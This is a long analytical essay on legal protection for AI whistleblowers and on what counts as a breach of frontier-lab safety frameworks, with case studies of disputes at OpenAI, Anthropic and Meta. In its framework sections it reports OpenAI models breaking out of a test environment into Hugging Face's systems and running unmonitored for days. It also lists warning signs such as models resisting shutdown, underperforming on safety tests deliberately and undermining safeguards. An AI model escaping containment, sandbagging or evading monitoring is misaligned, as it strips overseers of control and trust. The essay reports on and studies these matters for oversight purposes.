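Covered employees may also lack protection when reporting risks is part of their job, as it often is. Section 1102.5 applies whether or not a disclosure is part of the employee's duties, but section 1107.1 has no such clause. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend explicit protection for "duty speech", because an employer might otherwise argue that a researcher who raised a risk was merely doing her job. That would be a strange reading of a provision written for people who manage risk, but an express clause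 would remove the doubt.

The law is also inconsistent about how strong the employee's belief must be. A large frontier developer must provide an anonymous internal process, and a covered employee may use it if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. But she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI describes how an employee could report an honest worry on thin evidence, lose her anonymity, and be punished by her employer. She would have no claim for retaliation under section 1107.1(a), even though she used the process as the law allows.

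This mismatch probably matters most for early warnings, when there is little evidence. A company can narrow it through its own policy. OpenAI's policy requires only that an employee reasonably believe a safety concern needs further attention. That is a much easier standard to meet than reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger, though a promise in a policy is harder to enforce than a statute.

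SB 53 requires a large developer to send the reporter monthly updates on its "investigation" of the disclosure and on any action it has taken. Every quarter, the developer must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. The requirement for updates implies that the company will investigate a report of catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a rule. The law does not define "investigation", so OpenAI might argue that its review of AI Safety Concerns is enough. Still, a company that promises only a review for every safety concern would be wise to handle reports of catastrophic danger separately.

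### Substantial and specific danger

Some American laws protect reports of danger without listing specific catastrophes. Illinois's Whistleblower Act covers employees who believe in good faith that an employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". They may report the activity to a government agency, a supervisor, a principal officer or a board member. The Act sets no minimum number of casualties and applies to all employees in the state.

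Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has a similar test, but the employee's belief must be reasonable. It also covers some independent contractors. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act likewise requires a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It applies to federal employees, so it could protect a government scientist who evaluates a model but not the company researcher who built it.

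California's phrase "specific and substantial danger" is nearly identical, but section 1107.1 is narrower because the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. A recent dispute helps illustrate the difference. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

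A chatbot's danger to children would almost certainly not count as a catastrophic risk in California. If it also broke no law, the two California provisions would not protect an employee who reported it. In Illinois or New York, the employee could argue that the danger was substantial and specific, but she might lose because judges have a lot of room to interpret those words. A report of a general fear that a company is moving too fast would probably not be protected anywhere.

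Illinois has since passed its own AI law, SB 315. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee almost exactly as California's law does. Its whistleblower section also copies California's requirement that the danger result from a catastrophic risk, and the mismatch between good faith and reasonable cause.

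SB 315 protects whistleblowers, but it changes less in Illinois than SB 53 did in California. Illinois's older Whistleblower Act already covers any employee who believes in good faith that there is a substantial and specific danger. The legislature kept that act and amended it to mention violations of SB 315. SB 315 mainly adds an anonymous internal reporting process, notices to staff and a ban on contracts that prevent reports. The older act may also protect a covered employee whose evidence falls short of reasonable cause, while California still has a gap in protection for such employees.

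According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315's whistleblower obligations begin in 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits don't begin until 2028. So during the first year, a framework violation will not be a breach of SB 315 that an employee could report.

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no whistleblower section. This may make little difference to employees, since section 740 covers violations of law and its danger test is wider than SB 53's. But section 740 protects only people whose employment falls under New York law, which leaves out most frontier AI researchers.

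### The EU and the UK

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it covers. It defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the relevant rules. A report could therefore qualify if a company followed the letter of a testing requirement but used a test too weak to find anything. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it.

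Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of that Act. It is debatable whether this includes acts that defeat the Act's purpose without breaking its rules, since Article 87 refers to "infringements" rather than "breaches". The directive's broader definition of "breaches" supports including them, but a cautious employee would not rely on it.

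The EU AI Act's duties are broad. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk, so a researcher who thinks her company is ignoring signs of loss of control can argue that it is failing in this duty. She would then be reporting an infringement, and may not have to show that more than 50 people might be hurt. A danger the company has properly assessed and chosen to accept would be harder to report, particularly if the disagreement is only about how much risk is tolerable.

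Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to protecting such disagreements. It commits signatories to a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling staff about the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. The worker doesn't need to allege an infringement. But the Code is voluntary, and the measure presents these practices as indicators of a good culture, so it protects employees much less than a statute would.

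In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 directly protects some reports of danger. A worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show that the health or safety of any individual has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. The danger doesn't have to involve breaking a law, and danger to one person is enough. Because future danger must be "likely", the Act might not protect someone who warns of a small chance of a disaster. For more probable dangers, a Google DeepMind researcher in London has considerably wider protection than a colleague doing the same work in California.

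### The pending federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies across the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

According to Legal 500, the bill protects reports about security vulnerabilities and "AI violations". An AI violation can be either a breach of law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. This definition seems to suit many concerns about loss of control, because it focuses on how the company responded to a warning. But courts would have to judge whether the response was appropriate, which may be difficult when experts disagree about the danger.

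The bill has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that wrote in support to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

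Another federal proposal, a House package, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear what would happen to those laws' whistleblower sections. In California, section 1102.5 would presumably still protect employees who report violations of any new federal duties. But employees could lose protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that break no law, unless Congress preserved or replaced section 1107.1.

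### The case for a narrow statute and for a wider one

The risk to trade secrets is the most serious reason for caution about widening protection. The Institute for Law & AI, which favours wider protection, concedes that a law covering every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal secrets by hiring a competitor's employees. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

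The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the disclosure is solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general when the danger is lawful. If she has to reveal a trade secret to explain such a danger, the federal immunity would not seem to apply. A lawsuit by her employer might count as retaliation under SB 53, but she would probably not want to be the first to test that in court.

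The Institute suggests that if companies fear for their secrets, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that can handle them securely. Ganz and Koch also favour a wide range of subjects, but they don't recommend protecting public disclosures in the United States, because such protection would have no precedent there. Limiting who may receive reports seems better than limiting their subjects. The results of a biological-weapons test are equally sensitive whether or not the company broke a rule, so a narrow list of subjects wouldn't reliably keep them secret.

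The trade-secret argument is also much weaker against a broad company policy than against a broad statute, because a report made through an internal channel normally stays inside the company. The company may still need to restrict which colleagues can see the report.

Another argument for narrow laws is certainty. If a law protects only reports of violations, employers and employees can at least look up the rule. The Institute for Law & AI worries that SB 53's test for danger will discourage reports, even though it has numbers and a list, because the harm from a novel AI risk is so hard to calculate. A test of "substantial and specific danger" avoids that calculation but is vague, and an employee may find out only in court whether the danger she reported was specific enough. The wider test covers more concerns, but it is hard to claim that it provides more certainty.

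Another argument for SB 53's narrow scope is that a wider bill might not have passed. The Institute thought legislators had clearly drafted SB 53 to minimise controversy. Some opponents of SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious California bill that the governor vetoed, approved of SB 53.

Ganz and Koch argue that protection should be broad because AI develops faster than legislation and insiders understand the risks far better than regulators do. They recommend protecting reports of danger to public health, safety or national security, however the harm might occur. As a fallback, they would accept SB 53's harm threshold, preferably without its list of conduct. Koch founded AIWI, so this is an advocate's position, but the point about the pace of legislation is hard to dispute.

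Their statistical evidence is less relevant. They cite a finding that whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is already illegal, so this supports protecting people who report violations, but it is little evidence that reports of lawful dangers would be accurate or useful.

For wider laws to be effective, an authority must also be able to act on the reports. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a catastrophic risk involves no violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. An employee could therefore be fully protected for reporting a danger that the state can do nothing about. The company can always delay a launch or run another test, which is a good reason for its own policy to cover reports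 of dangers that the law leaves out.

In the table, "danger" means a danger that breaks no law or company rule.

| Law or code | Whom it protects | Does it reach such a danger? | Belief required |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | No | Reasonable cause |
| California, SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Covered employees | Only if it results from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause |
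| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Good faith |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Covered employees | Only if it results from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause |
| New York, section 740 | Employees and some contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Reasonable belief |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Reasonable belief |
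| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in November 2026) | Current and former AI company staff, including contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Reasonable belief |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors and others | Partly, if conduct defeats a rule's purpose | Reasonable grounds |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 (voluntary) | Signatories' workers | Yes, for systemic risks | Reasonable grounds |
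| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be at risk | Reasonable belief |

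## What counts as a violation of a safety framework?

A safety framework contains promises as well as definitions, forecasts, ambitions and descriptions of how the company currently works. A company can violate only the promises, and it is often hard to tell which sentences are promises.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned improvements whose goals are "not hard commitments". Missing one of these goals doesn't violate the policy, but leaving the miss out of the next Risk Report would. Anthropic publishes these reports every few months to assess the dangers of its models.

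OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls for certain safeguards when a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in any of them. This version, which people argued over in 2026, mixes requirements with "guidelines" and an appendix of safeguards that OpenAI calls illustrative.

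The table sorts four commitments from each framework by what an employee would need in order to prove a breach. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders who review test results and recommend safeguards.

| Framework | Commitment | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| RSP | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | The publication dates |
| RSP | Share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees | The distribution list |
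| RSP | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than models already analysed | The dates, once Anthropic has made that determination |
| RSP | Delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | A judgement about the lead, the model and the safety argument |
| Preparedness Framework | Run a set of automated tests on every covered model before deployment | The test records |
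| Preparedness Framework | Document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning | A missing file |
| Preparedness Framework | Halt further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Records of the work, once OpenAI has classed the model as Critical |
| Preparedness Framework | Deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A judgement about the risk |

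The commitments that are easiest to check concern dates, documents and recipients. Those that matter most for safety tend to depend on someone's judgement, or on a decision that only the company can make. An employee can show that 40 days passed after Anthropic decided that an internal model was unusually risky, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic should have made that decision a month earlier. Anthropic's own compliance check has the same limit, because the outside review it commissions about once a year covers whether the company followed the RSP's main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good.

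Both companies also give senior people authority that makes some violations hard to commit. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk or decide without the Safety Advisory Group. A launch against the group's advice is therefore not a violation in itself, although the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the RSP and receives reports of noncompliance. Staff can report to someone else, and a board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct, but investigators will presumably give weight to the officer's interpretation of a clause.

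Anthropic also allows itself to depart from safety measures it described in a Risk Report, if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in a later Risk Report. An employee who notices that a team has switched off a monitoring system may therefore have no violation to report for months. Anthropic says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but whether it has done so is again a matter of judgement.

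### Which framework has the force of law

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks, so a framework violation at one of these companies also breaks the law and can lead to penalties. Two of the five categories in the Future of Life Institute's survey therefore overlap for these companies.

However, the merger clearly applies only to the document that serves as the company's SB 53 framework. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, chiefly its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on 28 May, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Its Preparedness Framework still governs its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

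OpenAI's firmest promise about dangerous cybersecurity capabilities is in a voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework. It commits OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity and adequate safeguards do not yet exist. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same level of capability in almost the same words, as Tier 3, but does not commit OpenAI to halt development. In that document, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" mitigations and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

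An employee could still argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework is illegal. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. A false public claim to have followed the voluntary framework might also count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. Both arguments are less straightforward than showing that OpenAI broke a clause of the framework the law requires.

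The division also affects how each company handles reports. Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only the voluntary document, the RSP. At OpenAI, a breach of the *Frontier Governance Framework* would presumably count as Misconduct because it breaks the law, so it would get a formal investigation. A breach of the Preparedness Framework may get only a review, even though OpenAI promises in that document to "appropriately investigate" reports of noncompliance.

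### The case for limiting scope to written commitments

One reason to limit a policy to written commitments is fairness. A manager who approves a launch can read the framework beforehand and know what the company expects of her. If an investigator could later find against her because a colleague considered the launch reckless, she would be held to an unwritten standard.

Written commitments also let an investigation reach a conclusion. Anthropic commits to promptly investigating every report of noncompliance, correcting the problem if the report is substantiated, and telling the board each quarter about all reports, substantiated or not. This works well for a complaint that a team skipped a test. But if the complaint is that a model is more dangerous than most of the safety team believes, an investigator may be unable to tell who is right until something happens.

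A limited scope also keeps ordinary disagreement out of the whistleblowing channel. Researchers at a frontier company can disagree strongly about risk, and most disputes about whether a model is ready will end with someone being overruled. If everyone who was overruled could demand an investigation, the compliance team would become a second safety committee, probably with less expertise than the existing one.

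These are good reasons for limiting what a company formally investigates, but weaker reasons for limiting which complaints it accepts, because it can hear a complaint without finding anyone guilty. The arguments also assume that people can agree on what the framework requires. They usually can for the dates and documents in the table, but a technical disagreement about the more important commitments can easily turn into a disagreement about wording.

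### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to chief executive Sam Altman, it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires at that level. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied with the law, SB 53.

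The disagreement is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the associated risks, including that a model might get around OpenAI's monitoring, which could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model.

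OpenAI's reading is possible, since a safeguard is of little use against a risk that cannot arise. But a requirement stated without conditions normally applies in every case, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. An appendix to the framework also seems to favour the critics. It lists several claims OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one of them is that the model cannot act autonomously. On that approach, a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the requirement, so OpenAI would still have to show in a Safeguards Report that the model lacks it.

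In practice this difference may have been small. OpenAI said it had found no long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

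If an evaluator at OpenAI had noticed the missing safeguards and the company's policy covered only violations, any investigation would depend on how the company read its own table. Her protection against retaliation should be more secure, because section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. An outside lawyer's agreement with her reading of the text would be useful evidence. She would still have to show that the Preparedness Framework had legal force in February, before the *Frontier Governance Framework* existed.

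The same clause was at issue again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) wrote in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said at least one of them clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

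Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnston thought the models had reached this level on a plain reading, but he accepted that the phrase on severity was open to argument. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions on this point.

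On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed a model as Critical for the first time. If an employee had complained in July that OpenAI was failing to halt development, the company could have replied that no model had officially reached the level that requires a halt.

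### When the company revises the standard

A company can also change a commitment it no longer wants to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. The current text commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, and its own measures are worse.

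A researcher might believe that Anthropic is training a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards while a careless rival is close behind. Under version 2.2, she could have alleged that the company was breaking its central promise. Under version 3.4, the same conduct probably isn't a violation, so Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy no longer covers her concern. She could still report the company for publishing a misleading Risk Report or failing to publish one. Risk Reports are a new requirement, so they give staff more to check, but staff can mostly check whether Anthropic describes the danger, not whether it stops training.

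Smaller revisions can have the same effect. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. If the company withheld part of a report from an employee outside that group, she could have reported a violation on 7 July but not on 8 July. Anthropic explains that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. That is plausible, but the change also reduces the number of people who can notice that a report is wrong.

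Companies can have good reason to revise their frameworks, because early commitments can be bad ones. Anthropic at first required itself to carry out comprehensive assessments every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A missed test under the old rule would have been very easy to report but not especially important.

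Anthropic gives a strategic reason for the larger change. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and that it would strongly consider pausing even where the RSP doesn't require it. Critics may reply that any company could use this argument to excuse itself. But the argument is about which promise is wise, and a whistleblowing investigator is poorly placed to settle that.

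Changing a policy also differs from violating it. Even Johnston, while accusing OpenAI of a violation, described the minimum under SB 53 as adopting a plan and being honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the RSP, and the company has to publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day the changes take effect, so outsiders can criticise them. If Anthropic secretly broke the old text instead, outsiders would keep relying on a promise the company had stopped keeping.

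This defence works only if the change comes before the conduct. Calvin's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Anthropic's publication rule makes the order fairly easy to check. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lets OpenAI publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, so during that time an outsider could judge the company by a text it has already replaced.

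An honest and timely revision to a safety framework rebuts a charge of misconduct, because the company didn't deceive anyone, but it doesn't make the model any safer. If a whistleblowing policy exists partly to bring dangers to people who can act on them, it is odd for the policy to stop covering a danger because the company withdrew a promise about it.

A policy limited to violations also rewards vague frameworks, whatever a company's motive for writing them. When staff can report only broken commitments, and a broken commitment may also bring a fine, a precise promise is much riskier for the company than a vague one. No public evidence suggests that either company chose vague wording to avoid complaints, and Anthropic has given other reasons for moving away from fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid".

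### Dangers that no commitment covers

Frameworks also leave some dangers out deliberately. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure it. Capabilities that do not meet these and the other criteria may go on a list for further research. In version 2 this list includes several of the main warning signs of loss of control:

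- the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown
- deliberate underperformance on safety tests
- attempts to undermine safeguards

OpenAI plans to respond to the first of these by moving the capability to the closely tracked group. Until it does, an employee who sees a model resist shutdown may have no specific safeguard to cite. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control as a risk category, but OpenAI describes most of that category's tiers as exploratory.

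Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers misaligned AI systems. For these, the company mainly plans to disclose its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to do this itself but does not guarantee it. If it falls short and says so in a Risk Report, it has probably not violated the policy.

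Other gaps exist because nobody saw the danger in time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had never been monitoring the model that escaped in July. An employee who had noticed this in June would have struggled to name a commitment that OpenAI was breaking. The Preparedness Framework lists monitoring as one of several possible safeguards against misalignment, and it requires those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but a locked-down test may not count as that. The framework also requires continuous monitoring of security logs for High models, but that is not quite the same as monitoring what a model does.

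OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, even though this takes about 20% more computing, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An employee who finds a training run without the mandatory monitoring can now report a broken rule, whereas in June she could have reported only her opinion about what a safe test requires. That report would have qualified under OpenAI's own reporting policy, which lists poor monitoring as an example of a safety concern, but it might well not have qualified under a policy limited to framework violations.

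## When is pressure on safety work a reportable concern?

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes warnings that two OpenAI employees emailed to top executives months before the July breakout. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

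According to the published facts, the executives read the warning and put the schedule first. That may have been a serious mistake, but they did not suppress anything. OpenAI's current policy would accept the employees' worry as a safety concern. The executives' response would have become a second reportable concern if, for example, they had told the two employees to stop putting such worries in writing or had hidden the emails from the people who approve launches.

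### Decisions and the evidence behind them

A company's leaders are entitled to decide what to spend on safety and, within the law, how much risk to accept. A workable rule is therefore that pressure on safety work becomes reportable when managers tamper with the evidence, but not when they only decide against it. Someone more senior can still read a finding that a manager has overruled and decide differently, but nobody else can act on a finding that the manager has had deleted.

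Four signs suggest that pressure on safety work has become a reportable concern: concealment, a departure from an agreed process, a threat to the person who did the work, and a decision-maker who did not learn of the result. A departure from process is probably the weakest sign, since companies can have good reasons to waive their own procedures. An uninformed decision-maker is the strongest, because then nobody with authority has accepted the risk.

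| What happens | Usually a business decision if | Reportable if |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller budget | Leaders weigh the safety team's needs against other teams' | A manager cuts the money to punish or prevent an unwelcome finding |
| A shortened test period | Whoever approves the launch knows which tests the team cut short | The team skips agreed tests without a recorded exception, or the launch file presents them as complete |
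| A refusal to publish | The company keeps the result confidential but uses it internally | Managers also hide it from colleagues who need it |
| An edited finding | The author agrees, or her objection stays on file | Someone weakens what the evidence supports and hides the change from readers |
| An instruction not to write a result down | The author is still checking the result and will record it afterwards | The purpose is to leave no record |
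| A false statement to a regulator | It was an honest mistake, and the company corrects it promptly | Someone made it knowingly, or the company leaves it uncorrected |

Budget cuts are the hardest case. A cut can end a line of research more thoroughly than any edit, and a manager who wants to bury a result can always say the money was needed elsewhere. An investigator can rarely prove the real motive unless someone states it. Staff can still report the resulting gap in testing if the policy accepts concerns that don't involve a violation.

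An instruction not to write something down is much easier to judge. Lawyers have legitimate reasons to restrict who sees a sensitive document, but that is different from telling people not to write it.

### A rushed test and unpublished research

The best-known complaint about a shortened test concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety team members felt pressure to speed up a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks. OpenAI reportedly compressed the testing into one week. In the Post's article, which the Sun Journal also ran, one of the three said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

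Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI spokesman Lindsey Held acknowledged the launch had been stressful. The company denied cutting corners. According to OpenAI's safety report for the model, the *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red-teamers tested versions of it between early March and late June. That doesn't answer the complaint, because the complaint was about the protocol for catastrophic risks, and some of the red-teaming took place after the launch.

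The length of a test, even one as short as a week, doesn't settle which category it belongs in. If the leaders who approved the launch knew how little time the team had, they were prioritising, and an employee could then report a gap in testing as a safety concern. The remark about failing at the process may refer to a departure from agreed procedure, which would be closer to suppression or even a framework violation, but the anonymous source did not say which step the team missed. The party is weak evidence either way, since a company can postpone one.

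In December 2025, a dispute arose over how OpenAI publishes its economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

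Both articles depend on WIRED's sources, so the evidence is thin. Even if the account is accurate, it is common for companies not to publish unflattering research, and OpenAI has no general duty to publish as a university does. The complaint would be stronger if OpenAI had published a study's favourable results as if they were complete while withholding the unfavourable ones. It would then belong under misleading statements, because the people harmed would be readers outside the company.

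### Erased findings at Meta

The clearest allegations of suppression concern Meta's research on virtual reality and social media rather than frontier models. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025), a researcher at Meta for six years, told a Senate subcommittee that the company tightened control over research after Frances Haugen, another whistleblower, took her concerns about teenagers' mental health to Congress in 2021. He said researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage, and that reviewers softened statements, removed findings from reports and had recordings and notes destroyed.

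He said that in one of his studies, 44% of people who used Meta's virtual-reality headsets reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem and not to write any report tying it to Meta. He also said that when his team found that children in Germany were facing demands for sex acts and nude photos, Meta demanded that he erase the evidence.

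Cayce Savage, who led research on youth safety in virtual reality, also testified that Meta was uninterested in prioritising its users' safety (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). Meta has denied the researchers' allegations, and they remain unproven. However, Sattizahn made his in testimony to Congress, and Senator Blackburn's office cites internal documents from whistleblowers in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*.

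Those documents describe a "Social Issues Protocol", which required research on subjects such as suicide and bullying to go through extra review in advance. A company could defend such a review on its own, because careless wording in an internal report can be costly in a lawsuit. Destroying evidence that children were in danger would be much harder to defend. An instruction to erase such evidence would count as suppression under any sensible definition, whether or not a written rule required Meta to keep it.

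Sattizahn's statement also includes complaints about matters other than suppression. He said that product teams rejected simple safety measures for fear of reducing engagement, and that leaders told him openly they would launch a social app on more devices without any safety research. If so, the leaders' choice was reckless, but they did not hide it from him. Under a careful policy, he would report the launch as a danger to users and the erased evidence as suppression.

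Cases where a company prevents research before there is any finding to hide are harder to judge. Sattizahn said Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. A senators' letter published by Senator Blackburn's office quotes guidance that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. The senators called this "willful blindness". A company can have innocent reasons to leave out such questions, including the teenagers' welfare. But if its stated reason is that it doesn't want the answers, the decision is meant to prevent evidence from being created.

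Frontier AI companies face a similar temptation, because their frameworks require expensive safeguards after certain findings. A company that never tests a model for a dangerous capability may never have to classify the model as having it. An evaluator who hears that her team will skip a test to avoid such a finding should be able to report it, even if the framework lets her manager choose which tests to run.

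### When the pressure falls on a person

The dismissal of the three OpenAI researchers shows how hard it can be to identify a threat to a person. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs. Its security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

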